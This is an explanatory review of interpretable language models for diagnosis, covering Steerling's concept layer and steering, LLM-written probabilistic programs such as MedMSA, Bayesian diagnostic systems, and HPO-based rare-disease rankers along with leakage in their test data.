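For much of the training, the program also replaces the model's own estimates of the named concepts with the training labels half the time. Madsen and colleagues tested phasing this out completely in a small model. The model predicted text as well as before, but the match between concepts and names stalled at about 2.6 out of 5 instead of reaching 3.7. Evidently, a model can predict text well without its concepts keeping their intended meanings. Those meanings depend only on the labels, which are noisy.

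A language model scores how well each concept's name matches the words that the concept's vector promotes most strongly. Steerling's average is 3.77, where 3 means that many of the words are off topic and 4 means that most of them fit. The same Mistral model also tagged the passages and named the concepts, so its scores may be too high. Madsen and colleagues say that no training objective rewards this match directly, which is true of the main training run. A later phase rewards the model for producing a concept's typical words when someone activates the concept, but the score was already 3.73 before that phase, so the effect was small at most.

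### Why the residual stayed

Without a residual, every score comes entirely from concepts, so the concept share is 1 by definition. Madsen and colleagues tested this with models of about 1.5 billion parameters. The model without a residual predicted text worse throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible of four endings to a passage, it scored about 31 percent, against 36 percent with the residual. Guessing would give 25 percent, so removing the residual eliminated almost half of the model's advantage over chance. Guide Labs kept the residual because it did not know how the drop in performance would change in larger models.

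This is the Steerling project's clearest measurement of how much transparency reduces performance, and the reduction is substantial. It may be larger still for a fully readable model, since three-quarters of the concepts in the version without a residual still had no names.

The release post describes a different experiment with a seemingly contradictory result. Guide Labs removed the residual from the finished 8-billion-parameter model and found only a small effect on several benchmarks. That model had a residual throughout training, but the training program regularly suppressed parts of it, so the model had learned to predict with only part of it. The residual may matter most during training, as a direct route for corrections to reach the rest of the network. If so, a developer could train with a residual and remove it afterwards, although a small average effect could hide many changes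 to individual words.

The researchers also gave up some transparency to save computing power. They chose to compress the vectors of the unnamed concepts to about a fifteenth of their size, which left the benchmark results unchanged but reduced the concept share in the small models from about 0.90 to 0.80.

### Steering

A user can push Steerling toward a concept by adding the concept's vector to the hidden state, which is called steering. The program adds the vector at every blank, from a chosen layer onward, and scales it so that the largest effect on any word's score is the same for every concept. Ordinary models can be steered too, but someone first has to estimate a suitable vector from the model's activity, whereas in Steerling the vector is already part of the model.

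To suppress a concept, the program subtracts its vector and lowers the final scores of the words that the concept promotes. It leaves other words alone because, when the researchers subtracted the concept "academic and commercial publishing" from all scores, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The concept had been lowering those words' scores.

Madsen and colleagues tested amplification on 72 randomly chosen concepts. The Mistral model rated each continuation from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and on how well it read. Prompting means putting the concept's name and description into the prompt.

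| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering, after main training | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Prompting, after main training | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after main training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after additional training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After the main training run, steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did but produced worse text. About a third of the less common concepts never became active, no matter how strongly the researchers steered. The main training run had not included injected vectors, so the model had not learned to use them. Guide Labs then trained it to respond to them, using about 400 million tokens with labels on individual words. Steering now scores about the same as prompting did without any special training.

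An explanation that adds up exactly therefore did not guarantee control. The sum describes only the last step, from the hidden state to the scores. The steering vector enters earlier and passes through several layers that nobody can interpret, and each new word then changes the context for the following ones. Guide Labs says that concept control could replace thousands of safety training examples, but safety would mostly depend on suppressing concepts, and the scores in the table are for amplifying them.

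### Does the cost stay fixed?

To measure what the concept layer costs, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: left-to-right and diffusion models, each with and without the layer. They set four computing budgets for each family and trained four to six model sizes within each budget, with more text for the smaller ones. From these runs they estimated the lowest loss that each budget could achieve. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token (for diffusion models it is an estimate of an upper bound). They then fitted the power law

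L(C) = a·C^α,

where L is the loss and C the amount of computation. The more negative α is, the faster the loss falls. A second formula estimates a floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The table gives both, with 90 percent intervals.

| Family | Exponent α | Floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left-to-right | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
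| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the concept layer shifts the exponents by a small, fixed amount and that the performance penalty does not grow with scale. But a fixed shift in an exponent makes the performance gap change with scale. With ten times the computation, the first exponent in the table lowers the loss by 13 percent and the second by 15 percent. For diffusion models, the figures are 11 and 15 percent. If these trends continued, the models with concepts would eventually outperform those without them.

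That is unlikely, and the floors show that something is wrong with the fits. The floor should mostly reflect how unpredictable text is, and adding a concept layer cannot make text more predictable. Madsen and colleagues give a convincing reason for the steep slopes. The list of concepts is the same length for every model, so the concept layer takes up a much larger share of the small ones. It brings the smallest network from 9.2 million parameters to 82.8 million, but is only about 4 percent of the model at 8 billion. The smallest models therefore perform unusually badly for their budget, which makes the improvement with size look faster than it is.

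The layer also changes how a developer should use additional compute. For left-to-right models, it raises the exponent for how fast the best model size grows with compute from 0.53 (0.50 to 0.55) to 0.62 (0.58 to 0.70). This increase is larger than the spread among three other research groups' estimates for ordinary models, which lie between 0.46 and 0.52.

The experiment's listed compute budgets span a factor of about 17 for the plain models and 31 for those with concepts, not the three orders of magnitude that Madsen and colleagues describe. Each exponent comes from only four points, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest compute budget in its own family.

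The results are evidence against a drop in performance that grows steeply, since that should have made the slopes with concepts flatter, and they were steeper. However, the distortion in the small models could hide a slow increase. The design also gives reason to expect only a modest drop. The residual carries whatever the concepts miss, so the output layer receives the same information as in an ordinary model. The concept layer takes up some parameters, and its penalties influence training, but it doesn't force the model to express everything in concepts, as a clearly worse version did.

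### Steerling-8B against its forecast and its peers

The researchers used smaller diffusion models with concepts to predict that Steerling-8B would have a loss of 2.61. The actual loss was 2.72. The prediction was good for such a large extrapolation, and much closer than the 2.25 given by a simple straight line. Still, the model gives the correct token about 10 percent less probability than predicted, and at the fitted rate of improvement a developer would need almost twice the computation to make up the difference. The forecast tests only whether models with concepts follow their own trend, so it can't show how they compare with models without concepts.

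Guide Labs could show that by training a model of the same size on the same text in the same way, but without the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues instead compare Steerling with models from other organisations. The main training run used 320 processors for about three weeks, so a company might understandably hesitate to repeat it for a comparison.

On seven benchmarks, Steerling's base model averages 51.6 percent. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

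| Base model | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% |

The six peers average 57.8 percent, so Steerling is about 11 percent below them, consistent with the report's claim of roughly 10 percent. It beats two models from 2023 and early 2024 and is well behind the others. LLaDA, which is probably the fairest comparison because it is also a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, scores 10 percentage points higher.

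The gap grew when Guide Labs trained Steerling to follow instructions. The instruction-trained version averages 33.6 percent on a different set of six benchmarks, which is 26 percent below the 45.4 percent average of five of the same peers. The base model was 10 percent below those five. Different tests and training methods may account for part of the wider gap. The concept layer could also be harder to maintain in conversation, where the concepts in a question and its answer may differ.

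These comparisons cannot isolate how much the concepts reduce performance, and they could mislead in either direction. Steerling was trained with less computation than its peers, which makes the concept layer look more harmful than it is. Guide Labs also made mistakes that had little to do with concepts. Late in the main run, the training program blanked out up to 80 percent of the text, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The training text also contained too little mathematics and code. Training on a further 150 billion tokens of better-balanced text raised the MMLU score from 30 to 46 percent and the score on school mathematics problems from 14 to 44 percent. The choice of data and schedule changed scores so much that a loss of a few points from the concept layer would be hard to detect without an otherwise identical model that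 lacks the layer.

### Do larger models become easier to read?

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) makes the bolder claim that models of this kind become easier to interpret as they grow. The paper tracks four measures: how well the model detects concepts, how little the named and unnamed concepts overlap, the concept share, and how well concepts match their names. All four improve with more computation. Detection and overlap depend mainly on the number of parameters, while the match with names depends mainly on the amount of text. The company suggests that a larger network has more room to keep concepts apart and that more text makes their meaning clearer.

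The match with names is the most useful of these results, because a reader relies on the names. Steerling's detection error of 0.002 is within 0.0004 of the forecast, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. In tests, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts to a passage. A program that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would have an error of about 0.0023. Guide Labs reports better evidence that detection works in the release post, an AUC of 96.2 percent, which is the chance that the model scores a passage with a concept higher than one without it.

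The more Steerling's named and unnamed concepts overlap, the less a reader can infer from the contribution of the named ones, since the unnamed ones may contain some of the same information. The measured overlap was 1.55, which Guide Labs reports as better than the 2.16 predicted from total computation. However, the company prefers a formula that treats parameters and text separately, because it fits the smaller models more closely. That formula predicted 0.62, so by this measure Steerling did much worse than expected. After instruction training, the overlap rose to 2.86.

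Guide Labs has released the model's weights, so other researchers can run checks without new training. They could report the share of named concepts separately, or remove the residual and count how often the chosen word changes. They could also ask doctors to judge whether the medical concepts are active at the right words.

### The layers underneath

All four measures concern the concept layer. The 32-layer network below it is no easier to interpret than any other. Training on labels can teach this network to activate "low blood pressure" at suitable moments without making it any clearer why it does so. In the dialysis note, the concept might be active because the model used Tuesday's reading, or because notes about dialysis often mention low blood pressure. In both cases, the concept would contribute 2 points to the word "fell".

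Madsen and colleagues accept this. They describe their approach as a guarantee for particular questions about the output, and state that they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". Their answer is reasonable and consistent with their definition of faithfulness. Changing a concept's activity at the final layer, while keeping everything else the same, changes the score by exactly the predicted amount. But a faithful explanation may still not tell the doctor everything they want to know.

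Steerling has two other tools that might help her. One estimates how much each word in the prompt influenced the output by changing a blank into the actual word in small steps and adding up the effects. Training included blanks and actual words, but not the mixtures in between. Blanking out Tuesday's reading would be a more direct check.

The other tool finds passages in the training data that resemble the output. Madsen and colleagues say that it measures similarity, not influence. It might show the doctor where a similar recommendation appears in the training data, but it can't find this patient's blood pressure, which is only in the chart.

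The concept list is also limited because most of its concepts are topics, since the labelling programs identified what each passage was about. The doctor can learn from a list of topics that a recommendation to remove fluid more slowly drew on "dialysis" and "low blood pressure", but she could have guessed that from reading the recommendation. A reason would have to connect the two, for instance by stating that fast fluid removal probably caused the fall in pressure and that a slower rate would make another fall less likely. A sum of topics can't express this because it doesn't represent causes or probabilities.

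## MedMSA: a language model that writes a probability model for a diagnosis

Unlike a list of topics, a probabilistic program can represent which causes produce which symptoms and how often. Ledley and Lusted described diagnosis as Bayesian reasoning in 1959, but somebody had to build the model, and nobody can write down in advance every disease and every offhand remark a patient might make. In *Medical Model Synthesis Architectures*, Collins, Berke and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model write a small program for each patient, covering only the diseases that seem relevant. Anyone who reads code can check how their prototype, MedMSA, gets from symptoms to a diagnosis. But the probabilities in the code are the language model's guesses, and there is little evidence that they are good.

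### From a patient's story to a program

One of the test patients is Sean, a teenage athlete with chest pain, lightheadedness and a clicking or crunching noise from his chest. The questions are whether he is having a heart attack and, if not, what is wrong with him.

MedMSA first translates each sentence of the story into a line of code. "Sean has chest pain" becomes `condition(has_chest_pain('sean'))`, an instruction to consider only cases in which Sean has chest pain. The function `has_chest_pain` does not exist, so the language model has to define it later. Next, the language model outlines the possible causes in English, along with which variables depend on which. At both steps it produces several versions, scores them and uses the best in the next step.

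The language model turns the sketch into a complete program in WebPPL, a programming language for probability models. WebPPL is not widely used, so the prompt includes several example programs. The language model then scores how much sense the program makes, and software checks that it compiles and that inference can start within 90 seconds.

Because each run can produce a different program, Collins and colleagues ran the pipeline 20 times per story and pooled the results of the programs that worked, weighting them equally. The language model merged different names for the same disease, such as "collapsed lung" and "pneumothorax". The researchers corrected its grouping of anxiety by hand.

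### Working through one program

The published example program considers four explanations for Sean's symptoms. Each has a prior weight for how common it is among teenage athletes, and a chance of causing a clicking noise. Multiplying the two and dividing by the total for all four explanations gives the probability of each explanation given the clicking.

| Explanation | Prior weight | Chance of clicking | Product | Probability |
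| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart attack | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.03% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 30% |
| Sports injury | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 67% |
| Other | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 3% |

The published extract leaves out how the program treats chest pain and lightheadedness, so the complete program may give a different answer.

WebPPL gets these numbers by rejection sampling, which draws simulated patients and keeps only those whose chests click, about one teenage athlete in seven. MedMSA takes 5,000 samples from each program. On average, fewer than two of them would be heart attacks, so the estimate for the most dangerous possibility depends on one or two random draws. The multiplication in the table has no sampling noise.

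WebPPL rescales the four weights, which add up to 0.21, so that they add up to 1. The program therefore starts from a probability of almost 5 percent for a collapsed lung, although its weight of 0.01 is easy to misread as 1 percent.

A doctor who disagrees with a number can change it and run the program again. Suppose she thinks sports injuries cause clicking 5 percent of the time instead of 20. The probability of a collapsed lung then rises to 60 percent, making it the most likely explanation. Collins and colleagues made a similar change to a program for an older Sean. They replaced the statement that he does not exercise with its opposite to see how his risk of a heart attack changed. An edit here has exactly the effect the code implies, unlike steering a concept in Steerling. But the diagnosis in the first example depends heavily on a single number, and the program gives no source for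 it.

### Errors that a reader can find

In some of the programs, the language model wrote the correct `condition` lines but marked them as comments, which WebPPL ignores. Such a program runs normally but prints a diagnosis that doesn't take the patient's symptoms into account. In the example above, losing the line about clicking would leave the probability of a collapsed lung at 5 percent instead of 30. The researchers could find the bug because the code was readable, although that had not prevented it. They wrote software that restores the lines.

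Other faults need medical knowledge to spot. Collins and colleagues point out that being an athlete should perhaps lower Sean's risk of a heart attack, but in the program only his age does. The language model may also have copied the weight of 0.1 for "other" from the prompt. One of the example programs there, about a traveller with dysentery, gives its own "other" category the same weight.

The program shows how WebPPL computed the probabilities, but not why the language model chose 0.9 for one chance and 0.2 for another. Comments in the code give reasons, such as heart attacks being extremely rare in teenagers, but like a chain of thought, they may not reflect how the model actually chose the numbers.

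### Diseases that a program leaves out

Bayesian inference can't raise a probability from zero, so if a program does not list a disease, no symptom can make it the diagnosis. A doctor who reads the program may not notice the omission. Ten of the 20 programs for the clicking chest case ran, and only four of those included a collapsed lung. Because the ten programs have equal weight, the pooled probability of a collapsed lung can't exceed 40 percent, however strong the evidence. If each of the four assigned it a probability of 30 percent, the pooled probability would be 12 percent.

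The pooled result therefore mixes the probability of a collapsed lung given the symptoms with the probability that the language model would list it, which is little evidence about Sean's condition. The result is even harder to interpret because "Other" includes a collapsed lung in some programs but not others.

Pooling also makes the explanation longer. A doctor can read one program of this size in a few minutes, but the pooled answer comes from ten programs that include different sets of diseases, so she would have to read all ten to explain it faithfully.

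### Four stories and one physician

Collins and colleagues tested MedMSA on four stories about Sean, all of which they wrote themselves. In the first he has only chest pain and lightheadedness. In the second he is also over 60 and does not exercise, in the third he is a teenage athlete, and the fourth adds the clicking. As the researchers expected, MedMSA rated a heart attack more likely for the older Sean and a panic attack more likely for the athlete, and a collapsed lung appeared among the diagnoses only in the fourth story. That story is based on something that happened to a relative of one of the researchers, so they knew which disease they hoped to see.

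Forty-two of the 80 programs ran, between 8 and 15 for each story. The language model was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024. A current model would probably write more working programs, which would reduce the computation wasted on failed programs but would not by itself make the probabilities right.

One physician, also an author, reviewed the results and found them generally sensible, especially for the two teenage patients, but thought the probability of a heart attack was much too high in the first two stories. A high starting probability may be the reason. The weights in the published program imply that an adult who is not an athlete has an 8 percent chance of a heart attack before any symptom is known. If the programs for the first two stories used similar numbers, chest pain would have raised an already high probability. The physician also objected that "other" is not a diagnosis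 and that its probability was too high.

The paper presents MedMSA as a proof of concept that needs much more verification. It does not compare MedMSA's diagnoses with the language model's own, so it does not show whether the program improves on them.

### Comparisons with the language model alone

MedMSA takes its procedure almost unchanged from *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025), which tested it on stories about sport. People read the results of several matches and judged how strong each athlete was, how hard they had tried and who would win next. The programs' average estimates were closer to people's judgments than the answers the same language model gave without a program, whether or not it used chain of thought. The advantage was largest when the stories contained unexpected details that other participants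 had made up, such as an energy drink or a pulled muscle. For biathlon, the two methods did about equally well.

In the disagreements that Wong and colleagues examined, the language model alone seemed to overreact to surprising results. One loss by a fast runner was sometimes enough to reverse its estimate of who was faster. A program with explicit priors is less likely to do this, which would help in a clinic, where one strange symptom can distract from the others. However, the experiments measure resemblance to human judgment, and people often misjudge probabilities. Many programs also failed to model how a pulled shoulder should weaken an athlete in later matches, until the researchers supplied code for reasoning about the order of events. Order also matters on a dialysis ward, where a fall in blood pressure before treatment means something different from a fall during it.

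BIRD, a system that Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built for everyday decisions, avoids asking the language model for exact probabilities. The model lists factors that might affect a decision, such as whether a site for a charging station is on a busy highway. It then looks at up to 128 complete combinations of factors and rates each outcome in words, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". BIRD converts the words to numbers and adjusts one probability pⱼ per factor value until the following formula fits them:

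P(outcome | all factors) = Πpⱼ / [Πpⱼ + Π(1 − pⱼ)].

Two factors that each give an outcome a probability of 0.75 combine to give 0.5625/(0.5625 + 0.0625) = 0.9. The formula assumes that each outcome starts at a 50 percent chance, which is reasonable for charging stations but dangerous for diagnosis. Starting at 50 percent for a collapsed lung would raise Sean's probability of having one from 30 to about 90 percent.

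Feng and colleagues tested the probabilities on 350 pairs of conditions that support the same outcome. They compared each system's answers with people's judgments of which condition supports the outcome more, or whether the two support it equally. BIRD scored 0.59, against about 0.3 for language models that stated a probability for each condition separately. Random guessing scores 0.33. Much of the gap between BIRD and the language models seems to come from how the question was asked, because GPT-4 scored 0.54 when it saw both conditions together and only had to choose. Language models may be able to identify the stronger condition and still give both the same round number. Such a tie was usually wrong, since people saw a difference in 88 percent of the pairs.

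The advantage also shrinks when the task is to pick the more likely outcome. These results are for Llama 3.1 70B, with accuracy measured only where BIRD gave an answer.

| Test | BIRD | Chain of thought | No answer from BIRD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TODAY (order of events) | 74.3% | 72.6% | 34% |
| PLASMA (planning) | 73.0% | 71.5% | 19% |
| COMMON2SENSE (common sense) | 92.3% | 90.8% | 27% |

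BIRD gives no answer when it can't match the situation to any of its factors. Feng and colleagues suggest falling back on chain of thought in those cases, but the overall gain would then be only a little over one percentage point, and a fifth to a third of the answers would lack the readable model. With the older Llama 2, BIRD was less accurate than chain of thought on two of the three tests.

Feng and colleagues also examined cases in which BIRD with Llama 2 was wrong and chain of thought was right. In 57 percent, the factors did not cover everything in the situation. In another 30 percent, the language model matched the situation to the wrong factor values. In the remaining 13 percent, the error came from the final probability. So most of these errors arose in turning text into a model, the same stage at which six of Sean's ten programs left out a collapsed lung.

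### Who makes the diagnosis

*MoBayes* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model only to phrase questions and turn a patient's answers into structured data. A separate program keeps a probability for every disease in a fixed list and chooses the next question by how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis.

In Sean's example, the four explanations have an entropy of 1.23 bits before anyone asks about clicking. The entropy falls to 1.08 bits if the answer is yes and 1.04 if it is no, so the question removes about 0.19 bits on average. The program would calculate this average for every possible question and ask the one that removes the most. But entropy measures uncertainty, not harm, so the program can choose a question that separates two harmless conditions over one that might rule out a heart attack.

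Once a disease's probability reaches a chosen threshold, the program gives that disease as its diagnosis. If none reaches it before the questions run out, the program gives no diagnosis. With a threshold of 90 percent, it would not yet diagnose Sean, whose most likely explanation has a probability of 67 percent. The threshold makes the tradeoff between accuracy and coverage explicit, since a hospital can raise it to make fewer mistakes and leave more patients to its doctors.

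Kesmen and colleagues report that MoBayes beats leading language models that conduct the whole interview themselves. In one comparison, it did so even when its probabilities came from the same language model that played the competing doctor, either GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1. This is good evidence for the idea behind MedMSA, because both systems had the same source of medical knowledge and only one used it for Bayesian inference. But the patients were simulated, and the researchers supplied the list of 18 diseases, so the comparison didn't test whether a program would omit a possible diagnosis, such as a collapsed lung.

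The threshold is reliable only if the probabilities are accurate, and they can be wrong because MoBayes treats symptoms as independent once the disease is known. Suppose fever and chills are each four times as likely with flu as with a rival disease that starts out equally probable. Fever alone makes flu 80 percent likely. Adding chills raises that to 94 percent, even if nearly everyone with a fever also has chills and the second symptom adds almost no information. The program would then cross a 90 percent threshold too early. Kesmen and colleagues mention richer models that could represent such links, but inference would be slower and building the tables would require many more questions to the language model.

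In *ProbMedTOD*, Saley, Gurnani and colleagues (2026) give the language model more influence. The model collects symptoms and risk factors from a small set of patient notes, connects them to diseases using one reference page per disease from sources such as the NHS, and estimates the probabilities. The resulting Bayesian network tracks the diagnosis during the interview. On synthetic patients and simulated interviews based on hospital notes, they report better results than language models alone or with retrieved documents, especially for smaller models.

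In this network, a symptom with no arrow from a disease has a 0.1 percent chance of occurring with it. If half the patients with a rival disease have the symptom, its presence favours the rival by about 500 to 1. A web page that omits one symptom can therefore lead the network to all but rule out the correct diagnosis. To allow for such errors, Saley and colleagues have the language model weigh the network's probabilities against the whole conversation before it ranks the diseases. This may well improve accuracy, but the network no longer completely explains the diagnosis. A doctor could read that tuberculosis has a probability of 89 percent and not know whether the language model relied on that figure or overrode it. In MoBayes, by contrast, the program that holds the probabilities also makes the decision.

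Saley and colleagues publish some of their network's probabilities, and one looks wrong. In their network, pneumonia has a 90.4 percent chance of making a patient cough up blood, the same as its chance of causing a cough, while the figure for tuberculosis is 36.3 percent. Most people with pneumonia do not cough up blood. The number could be a misprint, but a doctor would question it either way, which she could not do if the same estimate were buried in a language model's weights.

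### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. For example, about 30 percent of the patients to whom it gives a 30 percent chance of a collapsed lung should have one. Collins and colleagues write that predictions from formal inference would be "calibrated under uncertainty by design". This is true if real patients follow the probabilities in the program. Otherwise, Bayesian inference guarantees only that the answers are consistent with each other, and they can be consistently wrong, as the physician thought they were about heart attacks. Testing calibration takes many patients with known diagnoses, and Sean's four stories include no known diagnoses.

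Human judgment is hard to use as a substitute. Feng and colleagues first asked seven people to give a probability for each condition separately, but they could not agree. The researchers then chose a test of paired conditions, which shows whether BIRD puts conditions in the right order. A system could get every pair right even if all its probabilities were 20 points too high.

*Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) provides some direct evidence about the medical numbers that language models supply. It had GPT-4o propose ten plausible values for each laboratory result missing from a patient's record, and compared them with real values. On a normalised measure of distance between distributions, where 0 is a perfect match, GPT-4o averaged 0.11 for diabetes data and 0.13 for hepatitis data. The smaller GPT-4o mini averaged 0.12 and 0.17. The paper calls this strong agreement,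 but the hepatitis scores had a spread larger than their average, so some tests probably matched much worse than others. The comparison also pools all patients, so the overall distribution can be right even if the model gives the high values to the wrong people, as can happen in synthetic tables whose columns are each correct.

The numbers don't have to come from a language model in any of these designs. In one test, MoBayes gets them from counts in about a million synthetic patient records, and a hospital could do the same with its own records. For rare diseases, the hospital would have too few patients for this to work and would need a database in which specialists have already recorded which symptoms each disease causes and how often.

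## Rare-disease diagnosis with the Human Phenotype Ontology

Specialists have already built such a database for rare genetic diseases. The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) is a standard vocabulary of signs and symptoms, and a companion table links its terms to diseases. Since 2009, programs have used the HPO to rank possible diagnoses by scores that a doctor could work out by hand. Language models are now an alternative to these programs, and newer systems combine the two. The combined systems are usually more accurate, but a doctor can learn less about the ranking from their explanations than from the old scores.

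### Scoring a match

The HPO has over 18,000 terms and more than 156,000 links to hereditary diseases, according to Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*. The terms run from general to specific. For example, "Abnormality of the nervous system" covers seizures, including particular kinds of seizure. A disease linked to a specific term is also treated as linked to every more general term that covers it.

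A finding is informative if few diseases cause it. If n of N diseases have a link to a term t, the term's information content in bits is

IC(t) = log₂(N/n).

Singling out one disease among 8,000 takes about 13 bits of information. A term linked to 8 of the diseases provides about 10 bits, which is almost enough on its own. A term linked to 2,000 provides only 2 bits, so it would take seven such terms, all independent of one another.

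Doctors often record a slightly different term from the one in the disease's profile. The program then finds the most informative term that lies above both and uses that term's bits as the score. Suppose a patient has three findings worth 10, 6 and 2 bits. Disease A's profile contains the first and third, plus a term related to the second. The most informative term above the related pair is worth 4 bits, so disease A averages (10 + 4 + 2)/3, or 5.3 bits. Disease B's profile contains the second and third but nothing similar to the first, so it averages (0 + 6 + 2)/3, or 2.7 bits.

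*Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of ranking to Phenomizer, a 2009 program. Phenomizer also converts the average into a p-value, which estimates how likely a match that good is to arise by chance. A doctor can see which terms matched and how much each contributed.

The score ignores how common a disease is and how often the disease causes a finding, and it treats two findings that always occur together as separate evidence. LIRICAL, from 2020, instead uses likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable a finding is with the disease than without it, so an absent finding can count against a disease. Both programs score every disease in the database, so they leave a disease out only if the database lacks it. MedMSA, by contrast, can leave a disease out of the program it writes for a patient.

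Other probabilistic systems also worked without genetic data. Ronicke, Hirsch and colleagues (2019), in *Can a decision support system accelerate rare disease diagnosis?*, tested a prototype called Ada DX on 93 past cases. In 37.6 percent of them, its first suggestion was correct before the doctors made the diagnosis, and in 53.8 percent the correct disease was among its first five suggestions.

### Exomiser and the language models

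Exomiser, which dates from 2014, also uses the patient's genome. According to *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), the program first filters out genetic variants that are common in the population or probably harmless. It then ranks the remaining genes by how well the patient's HPO terms fit what researchers know about each gene, including evidence from animals and related genes. It lists separate phenotype and variant scores, so a doctor can tell which one put a gene at the top.

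Genetic data make a large difference to diagnostic accuracy. Exomiser ranked the correct gene first in 82.6 percent of 4,877 solved cases from Britain's 100,000 Genomes Project, and in the top ten in 93.6 percent. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, cite these figures but compare Exomiser with seven language models on symptoms alone. Their 5,213 cases come from published reports and cover 378 diseases. The table gives the share of cases in which each system placed the right disease at or above a given rank.

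| System | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exomiser, without genetic data | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |
| Meditron3-70B (medical model) | 19% | 28% | 31% |

Both kinds of system worked from the same structured case records, but the language models' prompts also included the patient's age and sex, the age of onset and the findings that doctors had ruled out. The language models did worse despite having slightly more information. Software graded the answers by matching them to a disease ontology and accepted a general name such as "geleophysic dysplasia" when the true diagnosis was a numbered subtype.

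The result is weaker because the language models date from late 2023 to early 2025 and several of the researchers helped to develop Exomiser. Another research group measured a third problem, which affects Exomiser's score itself.

### Test cases that are also in the database

Curators take many of the links between diseases and HPO terms from published case reports, and the test cases come from the same literature. Suppose a paper describes a child with a newly discovered syndrome. One curator makes a test case from the report, and another adds the child's findings to the syndrome's profile. A program that matches the test case to the profile is then partly comparing the child's findings with themselves.

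Jiang and colleagues could measure this because the database lists the papers that support each link. They used a later edition of the case collection that Reese and colleagues used. In 74.6 percent of the cases, at least one link for the correct disease cited the paper the case came from. In 19.6 percent, that paper was the only source for the disease's profile. When the researchers deleted every link supported only by the test case's own paper and reran the programs, Phenomizer's top-1 accuracy fell from 44.8 to 12.2 percent, and LIRICAL's fell from 48.7 to 17.2 percent.

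To check whether the loss came from having fewer links, they instead deleted equally informative links that came from other papers, for 597 cases. Accuracy hardly changed, whereas deleting the links that came from the case's own paper more than halved it.

The corrected figures are probably lower than Phenomizer's accuracy in clinical use. In 510 of the 2,227 test cases, the deletion left the correct disease with no profile, so Phenomizer could not find it. A doctor who sees the second patient with that syndrome would have the first patient's paper in the database. But accuracy also fell in the other 1,717 cases, from 37.2 to 15.8 percent. The test diseases are also unusually well documented, with a median of 34 links still in place after the deletions, against 12 for the database as a whole.

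Exomiser was not part of this experiment, but it also uses HPO profiles, so its 35.5 percent is probably too high. These results don't show by how much. Language models may have been trained on the same papers, which would inflate their scores too, but researchers can't delete one paper from a trained network and rerun it, as they can with a database. In LIRICAL, all 739 cases that lost no links kept exactly the same rankings. The removal test for faithfulness is easy to apply to such a program, and here it revealed a flaw in the test data that the accuracy figures did not show.

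### A retest with newer models

The same group's retest, *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, August 2026), gave every system the same HPO terms for a sample of 2,000 cases and separated the diseases by rarity. Ultra-rare diseases are those affecting fewer than about one person in 100,000. The retriever in the last row is the group's own simple program, which scores diseases by information content, with the overlapping links removed.

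| System | Top 1, less rare | Top 1, ultra-rare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best of eight small open models | 40.6% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no reasoning | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Exomiser, without genetic data | 21.2% | 13.3% |
| Information-content retriever | 31.4% | 25.6% |

(The two figures in the first row belong to different models.)

A large current model beats Exomiser when neither has genetic data, at least on these cases. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Exomiser ranks genes and the other systems rank diseases. Different scoring probably also explains much of the gap between Exomiser's results here and the 35.5 percent that Reese and colleagues found. Still, their conclusion that language models trail the older tools no longer holds for the strongest models, and the retest did not include the leading closed models.

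Small models, which a hospital could run on its own computers, do well on the better-known diseases but almost never find the ultra-rare ones. The retriever's accuracy hardly drops between the two groups, presumably because it needs only a profile of the disease rather than hundreds of mentions in training text. However, its lead over DeepSeek on ultra-rare diseases is within the margin of error. A stricter correction for overlap also lowers its score from 25.6 percent to 5.2 percent, and the true figure could be anywhere between the two.

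With accuracy this low, a doctor needs to know which first suggestions to trust. If a system is right in a fraction p of all cases and flags a fraction c as confident, its accuracy on the flagged cases can't exceed p/c. A small model that is right 4.6 percent of the time can reach at most 46 percent accuracy when it flags a tenth of its cases, even if it flags every case it gets right.

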